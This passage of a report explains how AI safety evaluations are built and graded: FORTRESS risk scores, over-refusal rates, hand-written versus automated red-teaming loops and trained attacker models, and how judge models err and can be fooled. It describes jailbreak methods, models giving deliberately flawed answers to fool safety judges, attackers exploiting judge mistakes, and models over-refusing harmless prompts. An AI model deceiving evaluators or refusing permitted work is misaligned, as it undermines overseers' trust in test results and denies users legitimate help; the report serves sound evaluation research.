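Models that refused more harmless prompts generally had lower risk scores, but the trade-off is not fixed. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic cut over-refusal from 21.8% to 3.8%, and the risk score nearly tripled. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking then had half the risk score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with about the same rate of over-refusal.

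Knight and colleagues also calculated the risk score for a hypothetical attacker who uses the most compliant model for each prompt. The score was 89.0, compared with 78.05 for DeepSeek-R1 alone.

The best scores have since improved. By autumn 2026, the best risk score listed by Scale Labs was 5.78, less than half of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. But some newer models score worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. A later edition of Scale AI's *Fortress* gives 20.22 for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.52 for Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking, compared with 12.96 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

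It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from better safeguards. No FORTRESS writer tried to beat the models released after April 2025, so they are all in the position of model C. Their developers have also had time to learn from the public prompts, and a model can get a low risk score by refusing too much. A team that spent four weeks drafting new prompts against today's models in the same way would probably get scores higher than 5.78.

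### An older set and a much larger one

Scale AI had drafted prompts differently for an earlier test, *Adversarial Robustness*, which contained 1,000 prompts on subjects such as hate speech, self-harm, harm to children and illegal activities. Ten full-time red-teamers wrote them after passing three rounds of interviews, which included take-home quizzes and live attempts to get harmful answers from open models. They wrote 91.5% of the prompts from scratch without aiming at any model. They first practised on three chatbots that were not in the test, and Scale discarded the 212 prompts they wrote for practice. A colleague who had written none of the prompts and seen none of the answers made the final selection.

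This is fairer than keeping whichever prompts work, but it can't remove the writers' habits. They had practiced mostly on Llama 2, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and Scale admits that this could have affected those models' results in either direction. The writers might know these models' weak points, or the models might have been trained on similar attacks.

Models also refuse prompts more easily when nobody has tuned those prompts against a model. Of eight models tested, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the fewest highly harmful answers, 8 out of 1,000, and GPT-4o gave the most, 67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 16, but the margins of error, 8 for Gemini and 10 for Claude, were too large to rank those two. On FORTRESS, Gemini 1.5 Pro's risk score was about 58, four times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

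How the prompts were written is only one possible reason for this. The tests also covered different subjects and used different grading, since the older test counted an answer as highly harmful only if three safety specialists agreed. Still, a buyer would have had a strong reason to prefer Claude based on FORTRESS and none based on the older test. Scale AI retired the older test in January 2025. By then, several models were failing on fewer than 2% of its prompts, which left little to measure.

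The tests also defined harm differently, which affects the count. The older test rated phishing emails as harmful but never as highly harmful, so they did not affect its ranking. In FORTRESS, phishing belongs to one of the ten categories and counts as much as any other harm.

ActiveFence, a company that sells protection against online abuse and is now called Alice, advertises a much bigger test. It ran more than 20,000 prompts on six models, in seven languages, about child exploitation, hate speech, self-harm and misinformation. The undated announcement credits the company's subject-matter experts with the testing but not specifically with writing the prompts, so it is not evidence that experts wrote the 20,000 prompts.

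The figure of 20,000 prompts may also overstate the size of the test. If it counts every message sent, each prompt was sent 42 times, to six models in seven languages, and there were only about 476 different prompts. That would be roughly the size of FORTRESS's public half, with around 120 prompts for each kind of abuse. If all 20,000 prompts were different, the test was far larger than either of Scale's. Anyone considering buying such a test would need to know how many different prompts there were before translation, and who wrote them.

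### What kind of expert

The expert behind an "expert-written" prompt may know the dangerous subject, know how offenders behave, or be good at getting around a model's refusals, but few people have all three kinds of expertise.

| Expertise | Who has it | What it adds | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Chemists, scholars of extremism, child-safety specialists | Knows which missing details hold an amateur back | Prompts ask for facts that any library has |
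| Offenders' habits | Fraud investigators, content moderators, former extremists | Knows what offenders already have and how they ask for the rest | Prompts sound like a film villain |
| Skill with models | Red-teamers | Knows which requests get past a refusal | Models refuse nearly everything, and the test can't tell them apart |

FORTRESS's writers were mainly experts of the last kind. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the group lacked the deep knowledge that real malicious actors have, which could affect both the prompts and how the answers were interpreted. The pay also suggests this, since Scale paid the writers $28 to $31 an hour (about $58,000 to $64,000 for a full-time year), which is reasonable for a skilled generalist but unlikely to attract an experienced weapons chemist.

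Fitoussy and Zhang (2025) relied more on subject knowledge in *Mapping the Safety Gradient*, a study from micro1, a company that supplies human experts to AI developers. They had specialists in chemistry, physics, psychology, cybersecurity, neuroscience and linguistics write prompts in their own fields. They graded 740 answers from five models and rated 10.8% of Claude Opus 4.1's answers as harmful, compared with 57.7% of Grok 4's.

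The gap between Claude and Grok depended heavily on the field. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, psychology was Claude's best field, at 1.26, and Grok's worst, at 3.84. In chemistry they were only one point apart, at 1.97 and 2.97, so a team of only chemists would have found a much smaller gap. But Fitoussy and Zhang had no comparison group of non-specialists, so they can't tell how much the specialists' knowledge improved the prompts. A physicist also doesn't necessarily know how people misuse physics.

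Knowledge of offenders' habits is probably the kind of expertise most often missing. The people who have it tend to work for police forces, banks and moderation teams, and much of what they know is confidential. ActiveFence may be better placed than most, since tracking abusers online is part of its business. The gap is also easy to overlook, because a prompt that no real fraudster would write can pass every check in the procedure, whereas a chemist can point out a chemical error and a failed jailbreak is obvious at once. One inexpensive way to look for such prompts is to mix the test prompts with messages from closed accounts and ask a fraud investigator to pick out the invented ones.

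### House style, ageing and the strain on writers

Scale had its ten red-teamers work together on site so that they could develop methods, and chose them for their varied backgrounds and opinions. That variety may help less than the list of backgrounds suggests, because a photographer and a chemist who learn the same tricks from each other may end up writing similar prompts. Such a house style would show up in the results if a model's score changed a lot when the tester left out one writer's prompts. Neither of Scale's accounts includes scores by writer, though these would be easy to publish. The two sets also have some people in common, including two leading members of the FORTRESS team, so agreement between their results would be weaker evidence than agreement between results from two unrelated teams.

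Hand-written prompts become outdated even if nobody trains on them. Slang changes, fraudsters move to new payment apps, and developers fix the weaknesses that a popular trick relied on. The usual sign is that nearly every model does well, as on Scale's older set just before it was retired. The tester then has to find out whether the models improved or the prompts became outdated. Testing the models on new prompts from the same kind of writers, under the same brief, would help. If the models did just as well on those, the improvement would probably be real.

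The work may also be hard on the people who do it. Red-teamers spend their days imagining attacks and reading the answers, and the team that wrote the older set's prompts about child abuse and suicide also graded the answers. Knight and colleagues publish their writers' instructions and wages but don't report how the work affected the writers. Strain could also harm the test if writers avoid the worst subjects or leave. A tester would then find thin or repetitive prompts in those categories.

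Scale hasn't published the total hours for FORTRESS, but the drafting period had 20 working days. If ten people worked full time, as on the older set, the drafting took 1,600 hours and about $45,000 to $50,000 in wages. Each risky prompt, with its twin and checklist, would then have cost between $45 and $100, depending on whether the writers produced all 1,010 prompts in those weeks or only the public 500. This rough estimate leaves out the reviewers, the software and the fees for using the models. Even double the wages would be a small expense for a large AI company. Time is probably the tighter limit, since Knight and colleagues note that a single weakness can take a person hours to find.

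## How software generates and sends prompts in bulk

In automated generation, templates or another language model produce the prompts. A script then sends them to the model under test and saves the answers. MLCommons, a consortium that builds standard tests for AI systems, used automated generation to turn 725 hand-written phrases into 43,090 prompts for a test published in 2024. By comparison, FORTRESS's writers took about four weeks to produce between 500 and 1,010 risky prompts.

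The main designs differ in what the tester has to supply and in how much they depend on the target, the model under test.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Access it needs | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filled templates | Hand-written phrases and sentence patterns | A fixed list of prompts | None before the test | Nothing; it fills in the combinations |
| A model writing from a source | A list of harms or a file of incident reports | A fixed list of prompts | Other models to try the prompts on, if the tester selects by difficulty | Fit with the source, and sometimes how well the prompts separate models |
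| Personas | Short descriptions of people | A fixed list of prompts | A few stand-in models | The number of stand-ins that give a harmful answer |
| Loop of attacker, target and judge | A harm or a first prompt | Prompts fitted to one target, with a log of attempts | Repeated queries to the target | The judge's verdict on the next answer |
| Attacker model trained by reward | Many written goals and a way to score answers | A model that writes prompts | A model that will answer prompts throughout training, and an attacker model that the tester can retrain | The average reward |

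None of these designs requires a look inside the target. Some other attack methods do, which rules them out for most commercial chatbots.

### Filling in templates

Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, describe how MLCommons built its test. Experts wrote 550 phrases for harmful activities, such as "run an online scam", and 175 for harmful opinions. Two other experts checked each phrase. Software then inserted the phrases into 32 templates covering 13 kinds of message. For example, in different templates the user asks how to run an online scam, asks whether it is a good idea, or mentions having tried it once.

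The total of 43,090 prompts overstates their variety. About 63% of them (27,250) concern hate, because some templates have a slot for a social group and the software filled it with one group after another. The 100 phrases about hate produced about 270 prompts each, while the 110 phrases about weapons of mass destruction produced about 21 each. A single attack success rate for the whole set would therefore mostly reflect how a model handles hate prompts. MLCommons avoided this by grading its seven categories separately and using the worst grade as the overall one. The repetition can still reveal whether a model protects some groups and not others.

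Every prompt is a short, correctly spelled message with no earlier conversation. The test distinguishes typical, malicious and vulnerable users, but it uses the same kinds of message for all three, so their prompts differ only in the phrases. The experts also left out specialist terms to make the prompts safe to publish, which made the prompts less effective. Vidgen and colleagues say the method is "highly scalable but lacks diversity", admit that the prompts may not be very realistic, and advise against using this version to assess any model's safety.

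The team sent the full list of prompts to 13 models and collected 560,170 answers. Every model ran with almost no randomness and the same limit on answer length.

### Writing from policies, incidents and personas

A model can also write each prompt from scratch. In *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) used software from Aymara, Contreras's employer, to turn each of ten written policies into 25 prompts. The policy text was enough for all but three policies, including hate speech, for which Contreras also supplied hand-written examples.

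*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) bases its prompts on records of real events. Its safety prompts draw on AIAAIC, a collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. A model reads about an incident and writes new risky prompts around the same harm. Each prompt must then pass three checks: a rule-based check that it belongs in the test, a check that the source supports its label, and a quality score from a model. The incident is evidence that the harm is real, but not that anyone would ask a chatbot for help in the prompt's words. Many incidents in such a broad collection probably didn't begin with a chatbot.

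During writing, a small panel of models tries the prompts and shows which subjects are too easy. A second panel then answers all the candidates, and Deniz and colleagues calculate for each one:

separability = p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of models that respond acceptably. Separability is highest, at 0.25, when half of the models pass, and it is zero when they all pass or all fail. Difficulty, novelty and variety also count in the final selection, but separability has the most weight. Choosing prompts this way is sensible for ranking models, but it makes the average failure rate hard to interpret because the selection is less likely to include prompts that every model handles well. The models in the final ranking belong to neither panel, which avoids the unfairness of testing a model on prompts chosen because it failed them.

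Deniz and colleagues found that the safety ranking of models on the new prompts was almost unrelated to their ranking on nine older tests combined. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones, was −0.016. Two of the nine tests measured harmful language in the output, and the other seven measured refusal of harmful requests. With those seven alone, τ was 0.670. The new prompts thus ranked the models fairly similarly to the older refusal tests, and most of the disagreement came from averaging the refusal tests with the harmful-language tests.

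A list of harms or incidents also limits what the model writes about. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) replaced such a list with personas, which are short descriptions of people, written by language models from web text. A description of a nurse should lead to different prompts from a description of a lorry driver. The personas mainly add variety, so a tester who wants to imitate a particular threat actor would still have to specify that person's goal, patience and tools.

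Diao and colleagues sent a first batch of prompts to six small models and gave each prompt one point for every model that returned a harmful answer. They then trained another model, the verifier, to predict this score from the prompt alone, so that they could sort later batches without querying the six models again. They sent low-scoring prompts back to the attacker model to be rewritten. They collected the 820 prompts with the top score of 6 into one set and the 6,342 prompts with a score of 5 into another. The 820 prompts also worked on eight larger models that had not been used to select them, with success rates from 44% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 84% for DeepSeek's chat model.

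The verifier saves a lot of computing time, but it learned from the prompts in the first batch, so it may throw out a new kind of prompt that would have worked.

### A loop of attacker, target and judge

Templates, incidents and personas all produce a static test. A loop produces an adaptive one:

```
for each harm in the list:
    prompt = attacker writes a first prompt for the harm
    repeat up to the attempt limit:
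        answer   = target answers the prompt
        verdict  = judge grades the answer
        on_topic = checker compares the prompt with the harm
        save prompt, answer, verdict and on_topic
        if verdict is "harmful" and on_topic is true: stop
        prompt = attacker revises or replaces the prompt
```

The attacker, judge and checker are usually language models with different instructions. The tester can use the saved record to report success per prompt sent as well as per harm.

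*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that can start from the name of a risk category, such as hate speech. One component breaks the category into scenarios and another writes the test prompts. The system keeps a record of which attack methods have worked and uses it to choose the next one. It reworks failed prompts that are still on topic and replaces those that have drifted off topic. It aims for the highest success rate among relevant prompts, and when two methods do about equally well, it favors wide coverage and few queries. A separate component searches research papers for new attack methods, then programs and tests them before adding them to the collection.

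Loops vary widely in the number of model calls they use. On Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Zhou and colleagues measured a 60% success rate for two older loops, PAIR and TAP, but PAIR used 26 calls per test case and TAP used 762. AutoRedTeamer reached 82% with 14 calls, plus 82 calls outside the evaluation. A loop's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of calls.

A loop can also look suspicious to the developer, since one account sends many similar risky requests. If the developer closes the account partway through, the remaining attempts fail because of an access safeguard. A tester who counts these failures as refusals will overestimate how well the model itself resists.

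### Training the attacker

Training changes the attacker model itself, so it keeps what it has learned from successful prompts. Padmakumar and colleagues begin with a goal in plain language, such as getting the target to write malware. A large model then produces specific examples of the goal, ways of phrasing the request, and a rubric of criteria for grading the answer. The team assembled 36,220 training inputs from this material.

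The attacker model gets the lowest reward if its output is so badly formatted that software can't find a prompt in it. It gets slightly more for a correctly formatted prompt that fails, and a high reward for one that succeeds. After training, the model wrote more effective prompts, including for goals it hadn't been trained on. This is useful when a new kind of harm appears and nobody has yet built a good test for it.

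The reward can also teach the attacker model a very narrow skill. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that an attacker trained with an ordinary content-safety judge may learn to elicit only profanity, even if the judge can recognise many other harms. They therefore list their goals in advance and report success for each one. An overall success rate would not reveal that the attacker succeeded at only one kind of harm.

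### Checking the prompts

Few teams can read tens of thousands of prompts, so they rely on automatic checks and read a sample.

Repetition is the easiest fault to find. Deniz and colleagues convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compare the lists by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 for near-identical prompts. They treat pairs that score above 0.95 as near-duplicates and remove them. This can shrink a set greatly, as it did with AdvBench. But a cutoff of 0.95 mostly catches close rewordings and can miss prompts that use the same approach on different subjects, so it also helps to count common opening words and the number of prompts per harm.

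Rewriting can also make a prompt harmless. After several revisions, a request for a scam message may become a request for advice on spotting scams, which the model is right to answer. AutoRedTeamer's relevance check should catch this, but it may miss a harmless prompt that is still about scams. A better check is to show a reviewer the original and rewritten prompts, without the answers, and ask whether both request the same help.

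*AutoRed* reports figures that could be a sign of this problem. GPT-4o recognised 70% of the 820 top-scoring prompts as risky, compared with more than 99% of the prompts in four hand-written sets, and DeepSeek's chat model recognised only 8% of the 820. Diao and colleagues take low recognition to mean that the danger is harder to spot. But recognition would also be low if some of the prompts weren't very dangerous, and only a reader who knows the subjects could tell which explanation is right.

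Human readers are also good at noticing unnatural text. A template can turn a sensible phrase into a sentence that nobody would type, and generated prompts may be too tidy or too similar in length. Templates reduce the reviewing work. MLCommons's experts could check 725 phrases instead of 43,090 prompts, although this doesn't show how every phrase reads in every template. Reviewers have no such shortcut for model-written prompts. If a reviewer reads 100 randomly chosen prompts and finds nothing wrong, as many as 3% of the whole set could plausibly be bad, which would be about 190 prompts in AutoRed's larger set. A random sample may also contain very few prompts from a small category, so it is better to draw some from each.

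The attacker model may refuse to write the prompts. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests of AI agents, refusals occurred in 47.8% of tasks when the target had to write the next attack on itself, compared with 13.9% when a separate session wrote it. Diao and colleagues chose an attacker model with weaker safety training to avoid the problem. Refusals show up as apologies, empty outputs or suspiciously few prompts about the worst harms. If the software sends an apology to the target as a prompt, the target will answer politely and the test will record a safe response, so the tester needs to count these cases separately.

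Prompts tuned to the judge's errors are harder to notice because they look like successes. Suppose an attacker model writes 1,000 prompts and 20 of them draw harmful answers. The judge correctly marks all 20 as harmful, but it also wrongly marks 5% of the 980 harmless answers, which adds 49. If the tester keeps only the "successful" prompts, 49 of the 69 (71%) drew harmless answers. A loop or a trained attacker can make this worse by producing more prompts like the ones whose answers the judge mislabeled.

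AutoRed is exposed to this risk because the same judge model graded both the answers used to select the prompts and the answers in the final results. Padmakumar and colleagues reduced the risk for their unfamiliar goals by grading the final answers with detection software that was not used in training. If the success rate falls sharply under a second judge, or when people regrade a sample, that suggests the attacker has learned to exploit the first judge's mistakes.

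### How much the instructions matter

All of these systems need someone to tell them what to look for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) investigated how much the wording of those instructions changes the result. In psychology, the framing effect is the finding that people respond differently to the same problem when its wording changes.

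They first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and identified 13 ways their instructions differed. These include length, how narrowly the instructions name the harm, whether they give examples or define harm, what expertise they require, and limits on time or queries. Some were a single line, and others were more than 500 words. Instructions for people often listed forbidden actions, while those for software more often prescribed an output format and told the attacker model to disregard ethical limits.

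For the experiment, Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions from exercises run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the British AI Security Institute. A model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the levels were physical harm in general, loss of life, and loss of life with an emphasis on instructions for making a particular poison. This gave 45 instruction sets (5 × 3 × 3).

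The attacker model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 prompts for each set, and the PAIR loop refined them against five openly available models in 22,500 attacks. Some responses failed for technical reasons, which left 20,812. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each answer on a 10-point scale, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
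| How narrowly they name the harm | Broad 18.3%, narrower 16.1%, one specific harm 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | Without 14.4%, with 21.7% |
| Definition of harm | Without 18.7%, with 15.1% |

The partial recovery in the first row comes from psychological harm alone, where the rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. For the other two kinds of harm, the rate fell at each step, from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and the two narrower versions about 5%.

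The experiment can't show how much of this is due to specificity, because each kind of harm had only one example at the most specific level. Naming a poison makes the instructions more specific, but it also changes the request to one that developers guard against particularly well. Using several specific harms of each kind, some heavily guarded and some not, would have been a better test.

The evidence on the other three properties is weaker still. Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied the harm and the level of detail, but they only recorded length, examples and definitions as they found them. Whether the instructions had examples or a definition depended entirely on which of the five originals they came from. The difference between 14.4% and 21.7% therefore comes from comparing a few documents that also differed in many other ways, as the researchers acknowledge. The result for definitions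 was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). It is also unclear whether short or long instructions work better, because short ones did better only after the researchers adjusted for the other factors.

They suggest that examples give the attacker model a pattern to copy, while definitions may make it more likely to refuse. This is plausible, but to test it they would need to add and remove the examples and definitions while keeping the rest of the instructions the same.

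Feffer and colleagues also argue that the kind of harm named in the instructions matters nearly as much as the choice of target model. A typical change of target multiplied the odds of success by about 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied them by about 1.24. But the five targets came from only two developers, Mistral and the maker of GLM. The choice of target would probably have mattered much more with models as varied as those tested on FORTRESS, where risk scores ran from 14 to 78.

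Other parts of the study are better supported. The researchers repeated it with an unnamed commercial model, first as an extra target and then as the attacker, and found the same main patterns. Attacks succeeded more often with this model as the attacker and less often with it as the target, as one would expect from a stronger model.

### What people still decide

Feffer and colleagues conclude that people still have a large influence over what an automated test finds. People choose which harms to test for and write the instructions, and a test can't show that a model is safe from a harm it didn't cover. The researchers therefore want testers to publish their instructions or, where that would be dangerous, to describe them using the 13 properties.

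This conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact percentages. A system told to look for physical harm will produce little evidence about fraud, however many prompts it sends. The same applies to the other designs, since experts chose MLCommons's phrases and Padmakumar and colleagues chose their attacker's goals. Personas leave the subject more open, but a judge that someone has to choose still determines which answers count as harmful.

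The experiment provides much less evidence about how instructions affect human red-teamers. All five original instructions came from exercises with people, but only models followed the rewritten versions, and Feffer and colleagues say that such simulations can't replace studies with human participants. People can ask what an instruction means, ignore it or get bored. A definition of harm might even have the opposite effect on people, because it gives a crowdworker a clearer target but may cause the attacker model to refuse.

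## Grading the answers

A model may respond to a risky prompt without giving a harmful answer. It may answer a safer question, stay vague, or get the facts wrong, either by mistake or on purpose. If a wrong answer is convincing, it looks like compliance until someone tries to use it. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), researchers instructed models to give deliberately flawed answers to harmful requests instead of refusing them, then sent the answers to eight judges.

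Jailbreaks can also make answers worse. It is hard to check whether bomb instructions work, so for *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems, and then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals. Accuracy fell by up to 92%. This drop is less reassuring for newer models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test at Anthropic for *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, and the average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort.

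Testers have to decide whether to grade a model's attempt to comply with a harmful request or the usefulness of its answer. HarmBench grades the attempt, which is enough to show that a safeguard failed. To estimate how much a real misuser would gain, the judge also has to assess how useful the answer is.

### Five kinds of judge

| Method | How it decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Looks for refusal phrases such as "I can't help" | A model can refuse in one sentence and comply in the next |
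| General judge model | Reads the request and answer, and follows grading instructions | The verdict depends on the instructions and sometimes on the answer's tone |
| Trained classifier | Applies what it learned from labelled answers | It can fail on answers unlike those it learned from |
| Expert rubric applied by models | Answers specific questions that a person wrote for that prompt | It misses any harm the questions leave out |
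| Expert reading | A specialist reads the whole answer | It is slow and expensive, and specialists disagree |

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran eight judges of the first three kinds on the same 600 answers. All eight agreed on only 55.5% of them. Most of the disagreement involved the keyword program, which differed from one of the other judges on about 40% of the answers. Two general models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, agreed with each other on 94.2% of the answers.

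The researchers then added fixed sentences before or after the answers, which changed how the answers sounded but not what they said. One addition caused GPT-4o-mini to change 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". The figure was 1.7% with a stricter grading prompt, which told it to ignore tone and look only for usable harmful content. A different addition misled Llama Guard 4, a trained classifier, on 12.3% of the harmful answers, but no addition misled gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, another trained classifier, on more than 1.2%. Reports therefore need to specify which LLM judge or classifier they used and what instructions it was given.

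A judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer. When Zhou and colleagues submitted each original answer three times, GPT-4o-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on 0.5% of the answers and DeepSeek's chat model on 4.8%. An inconsistency rate of 4.8% is a lot of noise if the attack success rate is around 5%.

### How FORTRESS scores an answer

A rubric splits the judge's decision into smaller ones. FORTRESS has 4 to 7 human-written yes-or-no questions for each risky prompt, such as whether the answer lists the necessary equipment. Three models (OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judge every question, and an answer's score is the percentage of questions that get a majority "yes".

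As a harmless example, suppose the request is for a sourdough recipe and the rubric measures how much the answer would help someone bake the bread.

| Does the answer... | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| give the amount of flour? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| give the oven temperature? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| say how long the dough should rise? | No | Yes | No | No |
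| say how to tell when the loaf is done? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| explain how to make the starter? | No | No | No | No |

The score is 3 ÷ 5, or 60 out of 100. This seems generous, since nobody can bake sourdough without a starter. *ROK-FORTRESS* addresses this by weighting each question from 1 to 3 according to the severity of the harm. If the starter has a weight of 3, the rising time 2 and the other questions 1 each, the score falls to 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5.

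*ROK-FORTRESS* also limits its questions to harmful content, and it rewrote older FORTRESS questions that penalised answers for missing safety warnings. A two-line refusal has no such warnings, so those questions could count against a safe answer. As a further precaution, every safe refusal gets a score of 0.

Knight and colleagues compared the panel's verdicts with those of human red-teamers. The humans agreed with 92.03% of the panel's "yes" verdicts (its precision), and the panel matched 93.94% of the humans' "yes" verdicts (its recall). On F1, which combines precision and recall, the panel's majority vote scored only slightly higher than o3 alone, at 92.98 against 92.90. A panel from three developers may still reduce any tendency of a judge to favour its own developer's models, which matters because all three judges were among the 26 models that FORTRESS tested.

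These figures probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. Reviewers rewrote ambiguous questions and then discarded the 60 rubrics on which the panel and the humans agreed least. Removing bad questions makes sense, but some of the discarded rubrics may have covered harms that are just hard to grade. The human labels also came from red-teamers without deep knowledge of the subjects, so the panel could agree with them perfectly and still be wrong about the chemistry.

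### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

Even a good judge can badly distort a low rate. The correction requires two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it marks as harmful (another name for recall), and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it marks as harmless. The judge's count combines the harmful answers it catches with the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

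observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models. If a judge with 94% sensitivity and 97% specificity gives an ASR of 5%, the true rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.94 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.91, or about 2.2%.

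Out of 10,000 answers, about 220 are harmful, and the judge catches 207 of them. It also wrongly flags 3% of the 9,780 harmless answers, which adds 293, so more than half of the 500 "successful attacks" are mistakes. The distortion is much less serious for weakly guarded models: with the same judge, an observed rate of 50% would correspond to a true rate of about 52%. This judge overstates true rates below one third and understates those above it.

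The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from answers that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. If the estimates of 94% and 97% came from 100 harmful and 200 harmless answers, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0 to about 4.4%. With 2,000 harmless answers, it narrows to between 1.2% and 3.1%. When harm is rare, it is therefore worth spending most of the labelling budget on harmless answers.

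Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against using the formula in two cases. The first is when the judge is poor, because the denominator is then small and small errors in the estimates become large errors in the result. The second is when the judge's error rates are measured on one model's answers and reused for another model. In a test with biology exam questions, the judges graded one model's answers much more accurately than the other's, and sharing error rates between the models produced a confident estimate that the worse model was better. The same could happen in a safeguard test if one model refuses curtly and another discusses the topic at length before declining, so testers should label some answers from every model they compare.

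### Why precision is not enough

Precision can't replace specificity in the formula because it depends on the share of answers that are harmful. The judge in the example has a precision of about 97% if half of the answers are harmful, but 41% (207 ÷ 500) in the set where 2.2% are harmful.

Knight and colleagues report precision and recall but not specificity. They also report that the panel and the humans agreed 89.05% of the time. If all three figures describe the same judgments, we can calculate that about 77% of the humans' verdicts were "yes" and that the panel's specificity was only about 73%.

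But the panel's specificity can't be 73% for every model. If it were, a model that never wrote anything harmful would still score about 27, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.09. The specificity was probably higher for Claude because many of its answers were plain refusals, which are easy to grade, while the answers humans labelled came from the drafting stage, when writers were looking for prompts that worked. We therefore can't use the published figures to correct the FORTRESS scores.

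*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) reports the judge's error rates in the form the correction needs. Its researchers labelled 624 answers themselves and give the false-positive rate on the safe answers separately from the false-negative rate on the harmful ones. Specificity is 1 minus the false-positive rate, and sensitivity is 1 minus the false-negative rate.

### When the attack learns from the judge

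In an adaptive test, software may keep trying until the judge flags an answer, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 3% of its answers. After 50 attempts at one request, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 78% (1 − 0.97⁵⁰), if the mistakes are independent. A tester who counts success per request would then report an ASR of about 78%. An attacker that also learns from the verdicts can push the rate higher by repeating whatever fooled the judge.

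In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers ran several attack methods on four openly available models, and people labelled 6,642 of the answers that one judge had flagged as harmful. They considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper's text gives this share as 78%, but its other figures suggest that it swapped the two percentages.) In one comparison, a method that draws many answers and keeps the worst had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms.

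The 22% figure is a poor guide to how judges perform in ordinary tests, because some of the attacks tried up to 10,000 times per request. The title also overstates the result. Four other judges did little better than chance, but only on answers that the first judge had flagged, which exclude most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. These four judges were also older and smaller than the best judges now available.

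A sharp drop in the ASR under a second judge is a warning sign, but a similar ASR doesn't rule the problem out, since judges can share a weakness. For some requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, almost all the judges agreed with each other but disagreed with the human graders.

It is more reliable to have people grade a random sample of flagged answers from the beginning and end of a run, without knowing which part each answer came from. If they confirm 80% of the early answers and 30% of the late ones, the attacker has mostly been getting better at fooling the judge. The sample should also include answers that the judge passed as safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled none of these, to save money, so its correction removes false alarms but can't add the harmful answers that the judge missed.

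### Grading refusals of harmless prompts

Over-refusal is easier to grade, because the judge only has to recognise a refusal. Knight and colleagues used a single cheap model for this, GPT-4o-mini, which was right 95.47% of the time. *ROK-FORTRESS* uses Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The judge was 95% accurate, but most of the models on FORTRESS refused fewer than 5% of the harmless prompts, so the judge's errors could be as large as the differences between those models. The errors were probably smaller than that, because DeepSeek-R1 had an over-refusal rate of only 0.6%, which means that at most 0.6% of its answers could have been wrongly marked as refusals. With rates this low, a person could read every answer that the judge marked as a refusal, which would be about 20 answers for a model that refuses 4% of 500 prompts.

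A yes-or-no verdict also misses answers that are unhelpful without being refusals. A model might respond to a harmless chemistry question with three paragraphs about safety and no chemistry, and the judge would record that it answered. A short rubric for the harmless prompts, covering whether the answer includes the main things the user needed, would catch this.

### What a specialist has to check

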